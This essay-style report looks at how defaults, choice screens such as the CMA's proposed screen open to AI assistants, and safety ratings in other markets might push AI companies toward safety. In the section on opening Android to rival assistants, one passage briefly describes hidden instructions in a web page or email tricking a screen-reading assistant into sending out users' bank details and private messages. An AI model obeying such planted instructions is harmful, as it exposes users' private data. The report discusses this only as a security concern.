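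A switching cost of half a cent could still matter if a service improves as more people use it. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) shows how this could happen in theory. A default steers a few people away from a rival, whose algorithm then has fewer searches to learn from and gets worse, which drives away more people. Bing's records suggest that this loop is weak in search. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

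The experiment's participants probably didn't sign up on employer-managed computers like the accountant's. Allcott and colleagues say they may therefore have underestimated how hard it is to switch from defaults set by institutions. They also couldn't run parts of the experiment on phones, where changing a default may be harder.

### An experiment that includes phones

In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer set out to fill the research gap on phones. They designed 15 conditions, six for desktop computers and nine for iPhones. On the iPhone, an automated script can change the default search engine, so participants don't have to find the setting. The researchers track participants' searches through their exported browser history and check after a delay whether any change has lasted. They also ask participants to rate the search engines at both stages.

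Several of the study's conditions resemble those of Allcott and colleagues. Some participants only have to select a default, which can be the one they already have. Others must change their default, and some of these must keep the new one for at least seven days. But the study's instructions require the change, whereas Allcott and colleagues offered a payment that people could refuse. Requiring it can reach people who would turn down $10, although some of them may drop out.

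Other conditions are new. Some iPhone users pick from a list of five search engines, and two variants of the list put Google last or leave it out. One group gets a script that sets DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, as the default. Another group reads material encouraging people to consider DuckDuckGo and then has to change its search engine. Comparing those two groups could show how far information can replace experience. That would be useful to know for assistants, because people who rely on a safety rating are also acting on something they have read rather than something they have noticed in use.

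If the desktop findings hold on phones, selecting a default should have little effect, and using another search engine for a week should have a larger one. There are no published results to test this. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference 2026* (2026) lists the study as a poster and a short talk in February 2026, but the linked paper describes only the design, with data collection still under way.

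### What carries over to assistants

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given similar people different default assistants and measured which ones they then used. The closest is *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026), a study registered in January in which people choose between hypothetical assistants that differ in price, capabilities and whether a company or a public body provides them. This can show what people say they want, but none of the options is a default they already have.

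*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) reports a survey of 116 students and employees who used both ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. Of these, 78% knew they could change the model behind the university chatbot, but only 41% had ever done so. Many of those who kept the default therefore knew about the alternative. They may have been content with the default or may never have thought about it, and a survey can't distinguish the two without making them choose.

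In a larger survey, *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had come from a competitor. They attribute the difference to habit and default effects. But the result has the same problem, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left before the survey, which would raise the average among those who remained.

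Switching assistants is probably harder than switching search engines, because assistants remember their users. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes two kinds of memory: facts that users ask a chatbot to save, and facts that the chatbot infers from past conversations. A user could copy the saved facts into a new assistant in a few minutes, but the inferred ones are harder to move because the user may not know what they are. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT initiates far more of its memory updates than users do.

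Some people already stay with an assistant because of what it knows about them. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant kept using Gemini for personal hobbies because it already knew about their love of birds, whereas "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo." *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving becomes harder, both emotionally and practically, as people confide more over the years. It proposes that a right to take this history to a competitor would weaken the effect. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet put a price on losing an assistant's memory, as Allcott and colleagues did for changing search engines.

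Someone who has linked an assistant to her email, calendar and documents has to link the next one too, but only once. In the formula, this set-up effort belongs in c, where it shrinks when spread over years of use. If her employer won't let the new assistant read those files, it stays less useful for as long as she has it, which lowers q. A choice screen would not help the accountant with missing access, because Copilot with her files may be the better tool for her job.

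Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, weakens a default's hold because people can try a second assistant without giving up the first. How many do so depends on what counts as use. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% used two or more, but they recruited mainly from Reddit forums and professional networks, and most respondents used AI every day. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share of US adults who use any chatbot at about half. Pew's figures for seven chatbots add up to 116% of US adults, so the average user has used more than two.

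Regular use is much more concentrated. Apptopia (2026) found that 86% of US users opened only one assistant app at least five times in a month. That count would miss someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Copilot in a browser at work. Together, the figures suggest that many people have tried several assistants but rely on one.

People who use several assistants often divide their work between them. Zou (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,999 US assistant users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%, yet Claude handled a third of coding tasks. Someone worried about safety could similarly use the default for recipes and take medical questions to an assistant she trusts more. She would keep the memory stored in the default and lose very little.

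Because people try out rival assistants, they should also be less mistaken about how well those assistants work than Google users were about Bing. Their beliefs about safety will improve much less, because they can hardly test safety by using an assistant for two weeks.

A trial could still help a safer assistant indirectly, by showing people that they would give up little by choosing it. In the search experiment, an offer of $1 brought Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks, so many of those users had only a weak preference for Google. If people feel the same way about assistants, even a mild concern about safety could lead some of them to pick the safer one, as long as something prompts them to choose and they know which one it is.

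## What choice screens have changed

Regulators who think a default keeps people from switching often turn to a choice screen. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, hardly any Google users moved to Bing when they had to choose. Regulators have tried such screens in whole countries since 2010, with results ranging from almost no change to a fall of more than 10% in Google's share of mobile search.

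A British owner of a new Android phone sees a list of up to 12 search engines during set-up and taps one. The phone then installs that search engine's app and uses the engine for searches from the home screen's search bar and Google's Chrome browser. In every month since April 2020, a large majority of people shown this list have picked Google, according to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), the January draft of its rules for improving the screen.

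### Details that affect the choice

Only about 20% of the Android devices in use in Britain show the choice screen each year, because Google displays it only when someone sets up or resets a phone and leaves out its own Pixel phones. Chrome on computers and iPhones doesn't show it. The CMA estimates that an annual screen there would reach another 15 to 35 million devices. Someone who keeps an Android phone for four years gets one chance to choose in that time, probably while hurrying to finish setup. Changing Chrome's search engine later takes four to six steps, and the search bar needs a separate change. Some features, such as Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user draws a ring around, always use Google regardless of the choice.

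People who skip the screen keep the default, and they are likely to include many of the inattentive users the screen is supposed to reach. The January draft therefore rules out skipping, although people in a hurry may tap the name they know.

The order of the list matters too. The CMA's *Search SMS* (2026) describes a meeting where the regulator told companies it wants a random order because a top place can have a significant effect. One search engine asked it to keep Google out of the top places. The CMA replied that it did not want to make it harder for people who prefer Google to choose it, but that it might require users to scroll through the full list before choosing.

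If more than 12 companies qualify for the list of 12, the CMA's draft fills some places by popularity and the rest at random. DuckDuckGo wants every place filled at random, so that all providers are equally visible. Suppose 20 companies qualify and popularity decides six of the 12 places. Each of the 14 smaller companies then appears on 43% of screens, compared with 60% if chance decides every place. But full randomisation would leave each of the most popular companies off 40% of screens, and many users would have to look for the one they wanted.

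Under the January draft, Google would also decide which services qualify, assessing applicants every six months against four criteria. A service would have to search the web on a wide range of subjects, provide "the expected general search experience", be regarded as a search service by a significant proportion of users, and have search at the core of its business. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, object that such vague wording would let Google define the boundaries of its own market, and they want the CMA to decide instead.

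Users are generally comfortable with fairly extensive information when they choose a default, and often prefer it, which leaves some room for a line about safety on a choice screen. But some people confuse search engines with browsers, so any screen has to use part of its space to explain what the choice is about.

### Selling places on the screen

In 2018 the European Commission ruled against Google's contracts with Android phone makers. Google responded with a choice screen, which from March 2020 listed its own search engine and three rivals. At first, the rivals had to bid for their places in each of 31 countries, and a winner paid Google only when someone picked it. Economists call this a per-install auction. In a per-appearance auction, a winner pays each time its name appears on a screen, whether or not anyone picks it.

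The economist Michael Ostrovsky showed in *Choice Screen Auctions* (2023) that which companies win depends on whether they pay per appearance or per install. Let p be the chance that a person picks a search engine when it is on the screen, and r the revenue the company expects from each person who does. One appearance is worth p × r to the company, so a per-appearance auction favours companies for which that product is large. In a per-install auction, a company pays only when someone picks its search engine, so it can bid up to r however popular the search engine is.

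Suppose 10% of people would pick search engine A, which earns €2 from each of them, and 2% would pick search engine B, which earns €5 from each. Each appearance on the choice screen is worth 20 cents to A and 10 cents to B, so A wins an auction in which companies pay per appearance. If they pay per install instead, B wins by bidding €5 against A's €2, even though five times as many people would pick A.

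Per-install auctions also reward companies for making their products worse. A company can often raise r, its revenue per user, by adding advertisements, but this lowers p, the chance that a user chooses it. If it pays a price b for each install, its expected profit from an appearance is p × (r − b). Suppose it can have either a 10% chance of gaining a user worth €2 or a 6% chance of gaining one worth €3. In a per-appearance auction it would choose the first option, which brings in an average of 20 cents per appearance before the fee, compared with 18 for the second. In a per-install auction at €1 per install, it would choose the second, which earns 12 cents per appearance after the fee, compared with 10 for the first. More bidders push b up, which strengthens the incentive to choose the second.

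Ostrovsky found that the results of the 2020 auctions fitted this theory. In the first round, the little-known Info.com won a place in all 31 countries, while Microsoft's Bing won a place only in the United Kingdom. Google stopped charging for places in September 2021 and lengthened the list.

An auction for places on an assistant choice screen could work against safety in the same way. A company that kept advertising out of conversations about illness or debt would earn less from each user, and could lose its place to a company that allowed it. The CMA's January draft seems to avoid this problem because it would allocate places by popularity and chance rather than by bids.

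### What happened to market shares

The first large choice screen was for browsers. Microsoft showed it to Windows users in Europe from 2010 to 2014 to settle a competition case about Internet Explorer. It listed 12 browsers, with the five most popular shown first. The European Commission counted 84 million downloads through the screen by November 2010, and according to the tracking firm StatCounter, Firefox overtook Internet Explorer in Europe that December. But most of Internet Explorer's losses that year went to Chrome, which was also growing quickly in countries without a screen.

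A software fault then stopped the screen from appearing on some versions of Windows for 14 months, and about 15 million people did not see it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for the lapse in 2013. If the screen had been the main reason people were leaving Internet Explorer, its absence should have been obvious in the market figures. It seems to have gone largely unnoticed, although the fault did not affect every Windows user.

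The best comparison of search screens is *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025) by the economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which the CMA cites. They found that after measures against Google's defaults on Android, Google's share fell by less than 1% in the European Economic Area but by more than 10% in Russia and Turkey.

In Russia, the choice screen mainly benefited Yandex, a Russian company whose search engine was already more popular than Google's on computers. Many Android owners therefore wanted Yandex before they saw the screen. Google had also agreed to show the choice on existing phones through a Chrome update, so people didn't have to buy a new phone to see it. In the rest of Europe, few people knew the alternatives, even fewer preferred them, and mostly buyers of new phones saw the screen.

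Turkey's measure worked mainly by changing Google's contracts to give phone makers more freedom to choose another default search engine, and Yandex gained there as well. In the European Economic Area, Google let phone makers license its apps separately after the 2018 ruling but kept paying them to preinstall and promote its search engine. Market shares barely moved, probably in part because of these payments, which continue alongside choice screens. The CMA's draft does not restrict the payments, although Cooper and Arnao consider Google's default agreements the most significant barrier facing rival search engines.

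The EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest technology companies, brought a new round of choice screens for search engines and for browsers in March 2024. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues compared Firefox use in the EU with its use in places the Act doesn't cover. From 15 months after the Act took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher on Android phones. Some of the researchers have worked for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, but this kind of comparison is standard.

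The two companies' screens reached very different numbers of people. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone owners who updated their software and still had Safari as their default browser. Google showed its screen mainly on new phones that had Chrome as the default. Akesson and colleagues use a 2025 Vodafone survey in which 36% of smartphone users in five European countries planned to buy a new phone within a year. If about 36% of Android owners saw the screen, the average rise of 12% would mean a rise of about a third among those who saw it. The true rise among them may be higher, since many Samsung phones don't have Chrome as the default and so wouldn't have shown the screen.

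The Commission often cites growth in new users of smaller browsers. *The Commission's Seven Claims, Tested*, published by ICLE, a research centre critical of the Act, lists a 250% increase in new users of Aloha and a 164% increase in new iPhone users of Opera in the EU. ICLE objects that these figures are "inputs, not outputs". The objection is fair, because a browser that grows from 1% of the market to 2% has doubled its share but taken at most one percentage point from the leader. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) examined how the Act affected Google. Cooper and Arnao report that the shares of Google Search and Chrome fell by less than 2%.

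| Measure | Who saw a choice | Main rivals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers on Windows, Europe, 2010–14 | Windows users, apart from the fault | Firefox, Chrome, Opera, Safari | Internet Explorer lost share, but Chrome was also growing elsewhere |
| Search on Android, Russia, from 2017 | Buyers of new phones and many existing owners | Yandex | Google's share fell by more than 10% |
| Search on Android, Turkey, from 2020 | Mainly phone makers | Yandex | Google's share fell by more than 10% |
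| Search on Android, European Economic Area, from 2020 | Buyers of new phones | Auction winners such as DuckDuckGo and Info.com | Google's share fell by less than 1% |
| Browsers on iPhones, EU, from 2024 | Owners with Safari as the default | Chrome, Firefox and others | Firefox use was 113% higher |
| Browsers on Android, EU, from 2024 | Mainly buyers of new phones | Firefox and others | Firefox use was 12% higher |

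Both results can matter for safety. A small developer might survive because a screen doubled its users, even if the leader faced no pressure to change. But a screen can put pressure on the leader only if many people already want one of its rivals.

Many more Americans use ChatGPT than Gemini or Copilot, so a screen that let people choose it instead of Gemini might have an effect closer to Russia's than to the rest of Europe's. But people would be choosing ChatGPT because they know and like it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did slightly better, but fewer people know Claude, so its gain might be like Firefox's, a large percentage increase from a small base.

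### Opening phones to rival assistants

A place on a choice screen does little for an assistant that can't do what the default does. Someone who picks Claude but finds it can't read the letter on her screen will probably go back to Gemini. On 27 January 2026, the Commission opened two proceedings to spell out what the Digital Markets Act requires of Google. One concerns search data, and the other would open Android's AI features to competing services. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) describes them as the first proceedings under the Act to target AI directly.

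The Commission consulted on draft measures in April and adopted its decision on Android access in July 2026. Google has challenged the decision in the EU courts. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend it, so Google has to comply in the meantime unless the judges order otherwise.

This kind of access does not show users a list of assistants to choose from. The Act provides for choice screens for a "virtual assistant", as well as search engines and browsers, but only where the Commission has formally designated the assistant. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

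The companies' main objection is security. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps can see bank details and private messages and send them elsewhere. A web page or email may contain hidden instructions that trick the assistant into doing so. Google can test Gemini thoroughly before giving it these powers, but has less control over how another company's assistant uses them. Năsulea and Năsulea, who work for a think tank opposed to much of this regulation, argue that the Commission is making AI less secure.

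The Commission can reply that the Act lets a company take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its operating system, as long as it justifies them. Google could probably require a rival to pass a security test, ask the user's permission and keep a record of what its assistant does, if it held Gemini to the same rules.

This answer seems adequate for the largest rivals. Hidden instructions can deceive Gemini too, so the danger is a reason to set strict conditions for every assistant rather than give one exclusive access. The objection is stronger for a small developer with few security staff, or a fraudster posing as one. It then matters a lot who writes the security test, because a company that wants to keep rivals out can make the test very hard to pass. The exception also covers only the integrity of the phone's system, so it would not clearly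 let Google reject an assistant because its model gives dangerous advice about medicines.

Apple has kept its new Siri AI out of the EU. In June 2024, it also held back its Apple Intelligence features there, saying that the Act's requirements could force it to compromise users' privacy and security. It released most of those features the following spring, so the current delay may also be temporary. It may also be a way of bargaining with the Commission.

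For now, European iPhone owners have a weaker default assistant, which gives them more reason to look for another. Researchers could measure the effect of a default by comparing the share of iPhone owners who use ChatGPT or Claude in the EU with the share in countries where Apple offers the new Siri. The comparison would be imperfect because the new Siri may attract users through its quality as well as its default status.

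### The British proposal

The CMA has gone furthest towards putting assistants on a choice screen. In October 2025 it found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, meaning substantial and entrenched market power, which allows it to set special rules for Google. On 23 September 2026 the CMA (2026) published a revised version of its January proposal, mainly because more people now search with services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) details the 71-page document.

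| Feature | January 2026 draft | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Places on the screen | About 12 | Up to 12 |
| AI assistants | Left open | Eligible if they meet the criteria, including technical and security requirements |
| Trial of a rival | A "short, defined period"; the CMA suggested two weeks | At least a week |
| After the first choice | The full screen again at least once a year | A yearly prompt to choose a default |
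| Credit to publishers | Not part of the screen's rules | Services on the screen must attribute publishers' content fairly |

People would see the screen when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome. They could not skip it in Chrome on computers and iPhones. Rijo describes the yearly prompt as a small reminder. It is gentler than the January version and would annoy fewer people, but because people can ignore it, it will get fewer inattentive people to act.

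The trial is the most promising part, because paid trials won Bing many users in the search experiment. But nobody would pay British users, so the trial would attract mainly people who are already curious, and one week may be too short to get used to a new service. A compulsory trial would reach more people but would annoy the many who are happy with Google.

Publishers and a technology trade body argued against including AI services, pointing out that the CMA had left Google's Gemini assistant outside its finding of market power. Two respondents added that AI services handle searches for a particular website badly. OpenAI replied that Google's search service itself now runs on AI models, and the CMA largely agreed.

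Most of what is known about the companies' positions comes from their responses to the January draft. OpenAI's *Proposal for conduct requirements* (2026) welcomed the plan as a step towards competition but asked for more precise rules. Google called some of the proposed requirements unjustified and said the package's reporting duties would lead to "near-constant regulatory red tape". It also considers the pop-ups disruptive for users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants UK regulators to treat ChatGPT as a Google Search alternative*. DuckDuckGo supported a yearly screen, preferably on a fixed date so that small companies could advertise just before it.

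Mozilla (2026) stressed the importance of testing designs on users, based on its experience with browser screens in the EU and Japan. In the January draft, testing only "may be desirable". Cooper and Arnao want it to be compulsory before and after launch, because earlier screens failed partly for lack of testing.

Cooper and Arnao also disagree with the CMA about how to judge success. The CMA would look mainly at whether people know about the alternatives and engage with the choice, since someone who considers them all and stays with Google has still made a choice. Cooper and Arnao reply that awareness without switching gives companies no stronger incentive to improve. The CMA's measure is fairer to users who like Google, but switching is the better measure of commercial pressure on safety, because a company that loses no customers has little to react to.

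The CMA had not issued a final decision by early December, but it expects to do so by the end of the year. Comments closed on 9 October, and the CMA published the responses on 26 October, including new ones from Google and DuckDuckGo (*Google's general search services*, 2026). It was still analysing them on 5 November (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026).

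Even if the CMA adopts the proposal unchanged, the choice screen will cover only searches. Someone who picks ChatGPT will get it in Chrome's address bar and the phone's search bar, but holding down the power button may still open Gemini. The screen would not appear in Apple's Safari, where people in Britain make 2 to 3 billion searches a month. It also would not affect the Copilot in the accountant's office software.

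### Safety on the screen

None of the four eligibility criteria in the CMA's January draft concerns the safety of a model, and Google would have to select providers "by reference only" to those criteria. An assistant that searched well but often gave harmful medical advice could therefore qualify, unless someone argued that dangerous answers do not "adequately address" people's searches.

At the February meeting, a technology trade association asked whether the criteria would take account of consumer protection and security, and the CMA said it expected that they could. Its September announcement mentions "technical and security requirements" for AI assistants, but not harmful advice, emotional dependence or help for criminals. A service can keep its users' data secure and still help one of them write a scam. The rule on crediting publishers may improve safety a little, since a link to the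 source lets people check a doubtful answer.

The January draft's rules for on-screen text don't cover model safety either. They require an information screen, just before the list, that explains what a search service is, how the choice affects the phone and each provider's key features. Google would also ask each company for a short description of its service. When companies asked how the screen would show people "tangible risks", the CMA talked about explaining the choice and its consequences, with a little information on each service. So under that draft, any safety information on the screen could come mainly from the companies' descriptions of themselves, and every company could call its assistant safe.

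For people to choose on safety, the screen would need a score from someone other than the companies listed, based on the same tests for each. The score would have to describe the assistant people will get, including the free version if that is what the screen installs, because a grade for the whole company is too broad. People may also be unable to tell from the brand name which model an assistant uses. For instance, Cooper and Arnao mention a deal under which Google's Gemini will power the iPhone's AI features, so someone who chose Siri to avoid Gemini might end up using it anyway.

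Harm to the user and harm to others would need separate lines, because a single grade could hide a poor result on either. A parent choosing for a teenager may care most about advice on self-harm, while someone else may want to avoid supporting a company whose model helps with cyberattacks. Each line would also have to show how common the harm is, such as "gave dangerous medical advice in 2 of 1,000 tests" (an invented example), because people can't tell from letter grades whether a safer assistant is worth some loss of usefulness. It is unclear whether anyone can produce such figures reliably.

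Under the January draft, Google would review eligibility every six months, but companies often replace their models sooner than that. A score would therefore need to include the model's name and the date of the test. An untested assistant should have a visible gap where its score would be, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by refusing to take part.

Such a label might fit the CMA's principle that screens should present options neutrally, if every assistant had one in the same format. Listing the safest assistants first would be harder to defend, because the CMA wants a random order so that no provider gains from its place in the list.

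A regulator could instead require assistants to meet a minimum level of safety to get on the list. That would protect people who never read the label, but Google would have to give up some control over who qualifies, since it could hardly be trusted to judge its own rivals fairly. Once an assistant had passed, the requirement would give its maker no reason to make it safer. Only a visible score could do that, and the yearly prompt would be a good place to tell people if their assistant's score had fallen since they chose it.

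## When safety ratings moved buyers in other markets

If the accountant were buying a car, she could look up its safety rating. A safety rating is a published grade, score or label that compares the safety of products or companies. American car buyers have had crash ratings since the 1990s. Restaurants in Los Angeles have displayed hygiene grades since 1998, and families choosing an American nursing home have had a government comparison website since 2002. Labels are newer for connected devices, which are household products that go online, such as cameras and routers.

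| Rating | What it measures | Where buyers see it | How buyers responded | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car crash tests | How well a car protects its own occupants | Window stickers, reviews and advertisements | An award goes with about 11% more demand | Newer designs did better once testing began |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Inspectors' findings in the kitchen | Restaurant windows and, in San Francisco, Yelp | Interest in low scorers on Yelp fell by 12% | Researchers dispute a reported 20% fall in hospital admissions |
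| US nursing home ratings | Inspections, staffing and care | A government website | Many families find the ratings hard to use | Several published measures improved |
| Security labels for devices | Features such as unique passwords and software updates | The product or its packaging | The US label is not on sale yet; Singapore tracks awareness | Singapore counts infected devices |

### Buyers who switched

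Cars offer some of the best evidence on sales. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a government agency, crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit founded by insurers, runs its own crash tests and gives the best performers a badge called Top Safety Pick. Simply comparing sales of cars with and without the badge would not reveal its effect, because a maker that takes care over crash protection may also build a better car in other ways.

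Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, get round this problem by using changes in the rules. IIHS revises the requirements for its award each year, so a car with the same test results can win one year and miss out the next. One of the eight tests counted towards the 2019 award but not the 2018 one. Using registrations of new cars in Texas from 2014 to 2019, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%. For an average model, which has 0.6% of the market, that means about 66 in every 10,000 buyers instead of 60. Part of the increase is a response to advertising, because dealers and carmakers advertise the award, but that makes little difference to a carmaker deciding whether to spend money on safety.

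*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) found evidence that car buyers look only at the IIHS badge, even though IIHS also publishes a grade for each test. The badge hides large differences among the cars that earn it. The safest badged model has a predicted death rate of 5.5 drivers per million vehicles per quarter. The average is 7.9 for badged cars and about 10 for the rest, although some of that gap exists because careful drivers prefer badged cars.

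In the simulation, replacing the badge with a precise score would move enough buyers to safer models to reduce deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. If prices adjusted, the reduction would shrink to 5.2%, partly because makers of less safe cars would offer discounts. Keeping the badge but giving it to the cars that are actually safest would reduce deaths by 3.8%. The simulation assumes that buyers would respond to a precise score as readily as they do to a badge. That is doubtful, since they already ignore the detailed grades, so giving the badge to the right cars may be the more realistic improvement.

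Crash tests have also reached a large audience without changing what people bought. NBC's *Dateline* broadcast IIHS's high-speed tests, but Pruitt and Hoffer (2004), in *Crash Test Dummies?*, found no effect on carmakers' market shares or share prices. They suggest that the way the broadcasts presented the tests may explain this, and that people's impressions of which cars were safe already partly matched the results. Timing may also matter, because few television viewers are about to buy a car, while readers of car reviews often are.

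IIHS takes a more optimistic view, on weaker evidence. For *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, Cicchino (2013) surveyed managers at Subaru and Jeep dealerships after the Subaru Forester did well in a new test and the Jeep Patriot did badly. Dealers reported that Forester sales rose by 14%, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. But sales of all Subaru models rose by 11%, so most of the Forester's gain may not have come from its rating, unless that rating lifted the whole brand, as IIHS believes. Patriot sales fell by only 2%. If the dealers' figures are right, a rating can increase sales of a safe product while barely reducing sales of an unsafe one.

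Buyers can also overlook a rating displayed on the product itself. Public Citizen's *Support for Consumer Information on Vehicle Crash Performance* recounts that a 2005 US law required carmakers to label every new passenger vehicle with the government's crash ratings. But when NHTSA researched the label, it found that most consumers did not realise the star ratings were on the window sticker.

The way a safety rating is presented can add to its effect, as it did on Yelp, a website where people review restaurants. San Francisco's inspectors were already scoring restaurants for hygiene when Yelp began to show the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants then fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. Yelp later added an alert that appeared only for low-scoring restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, although the threshold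 for a low score had not changed. Purchase intentions don't always lead to purchases, so the loss of actual customers could be smaller.

Choosing a nursing home is hard, and people often have to do it when a relative is about to leave hospital. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, a review of comparison websites in the United States and Britain, concludes that the sites can't help people much in their current form. Visitors can't judge whether the information is trustworthy, it doesn't always cover what they care about, and the sites do too little to help them handle its complexity.

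A single star rating is simpler, but somebody has to decide how much each aspect of care counts. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, ranked 10,676 American nursing homes by the official stars and again by what consumers said they valued. Only about half had similar positions in both rankings. A safety grade for an assistant would require the same kind of judgement, such as how to weigh bad medical advice against leaked data.

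### The dispute over Los Angeles

A rating that changes what customers choose doesn't necessarily make them safer. The best-known evidence of a rating improving safety comes from Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying grades of A, B or C in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The result became a central example in research on public disclosure.

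*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) collected more data and concluded that the finding does not hold up. In the years before the grades began, the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state, so admissions were unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway. The same test also showed the same apparent effect in other southern California counties, where restaurant grading had not changed.

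The estimated effect of the grades depends on which area Los Angeles is compared with. Suppose admissions fall from 100 to 80 in Los Angeles but stay at 100 in the north of the state. The grades then seem to have prevented a fifth of admissions. But if admissions also fall from 100 to 80 in the county next door, which introduced no grades, the apparent benefit disappears.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their original conclusion. They find a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of the south. The southern comparison seems more informative because the outbreak hit those counties too. Restaurants near Los Angeles might also have cleaned up in response to its grades, which would hide a real effect, but the outbreak explains the pattern without that assumption.

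Ho and colleagues haven't shown that the grades failed, either. A few outbreaks account for most of the hospital admissions, so the total varies widely from year to year regardless of what restaurants do. When they corrected for this, their tests could no longer have detected even a substantial effect.

### Grades that rise faster than hygiene

Hospital admissions matter so much in this dispute because inspectors' own grades can't settle it. Suppose an A requires 90 points out of 100, and an inspector has found faults worth 11 points. A B could drive customers away, so the owner will argue about every point. If the inspector overlooks one small fault, not for a bribe but just to avoid an unpleasant conversation, the restaurant gets its A and nothing changes in the kitchen.

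*Fudging the Nudge* looked for problems of this kind in more than 700,000 inspections across ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, the research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors' scores in New York. A grade no longer helps people choose when almost every restaurant has an A, and owners can't be confident that a cleaner kitchen will earn a better grade if the result depends on which inspector turns up.

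Better grades can also reflect better kitchens. To tell real improvement from leniency, researchers need a measure that the inspector doesn't control, such as the number of people who fall ill. Such measures often fluctuate too much to be very useful, as they did in Los Angeles.

Restaurants can also avoid a bad grade by declining to have one. Since October 2011, inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, have asked managers at the start of an unannounced visit whether they want a letter grade. Some clean restaurants decline while dirtier ones accept, so customers learn less from a missing grade than theory predicts. The theory is that every restaurant above a certain standard should accept, and customers should therefore treat a missing grade as a warning.

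The Transparency Policy Project still credits the Los Angeles grades with improving hygiene at franchised branches of restaurant chains. A franchise owner benefits from the chain's good name even if the branch's kitchen is dirty, because customers expect every branch to be alike. A grade in the branch's window removes some of this protection.

### Producers that improve before buyers react

Ratings can make products safer even if few buyers read them. Carmakers made major redesigns to more models in 1995, when IIHS began its crash tests, than in a typical year before or after. They knew the tests were coming and seem to have prepared for them. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but results improved steadily among later designs. Carmakers may have had other reasons for the redesigns, but customers' reactions to the results probably don't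 explain the timing, because there were no results yet.

After the US government launched its website comparing nursing homes, the homes also did better on several published measures, including pain, residents' ability to walk, and the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* attributes the gains largely to steps the homes took. In a 2004 survey it describes, 80% of the administrators who replied had looked at their home's first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. About half of those surveyed did not reply, and they may have paid less attention to their ratings.

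This suggests that both the public and the companies being graded have to find a safety rating credible. A manager who thinks a low score is arbitrary is more likely to dispute it than to act on it.

Nursing homes might have improved because they feared losing residents, but there may be other reasons. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs 134 nursing homes for veterans, which face different financial and market incentives from private homes. It began publishing their ratings in 2018. *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting* (Davila, Mills and colleagues, 2021) found that the homes then put more effort into improving care. Professional pride or pressure from above may have partly motivated them, as competition does elsewhere. More effort doesn't guarantee better care, though, and homes may focus on what the ratings measure and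 neglect the rest.

When a company improves safety for fear of losing customers, it matters which customers might leave. Liu and colleagues explain that a carmaker's gain from a safer design depends on buyers who are nearly undecided between its car and a rival's. Loyal or captive customers will buy the car regardless, even if they care more about safety than anyone else. If most people who worry about AI safety work for employers that allow only Copilot, their concern gives Microsoft little reason to act unless the person who renews the contract hears about it.

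The rating's scale also affects carmakers' incentives. A carmaker just short of a badge has a strong reason to improve, because a small change will make its car look much better to buyers. One that has comfortably earned the badge gains nothing visible by going further, and might save money by doing slightly less. IIHS counters this by changing the requirements, so last year's winner has to keep improving to win again.

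### Large buyers and legal minimums

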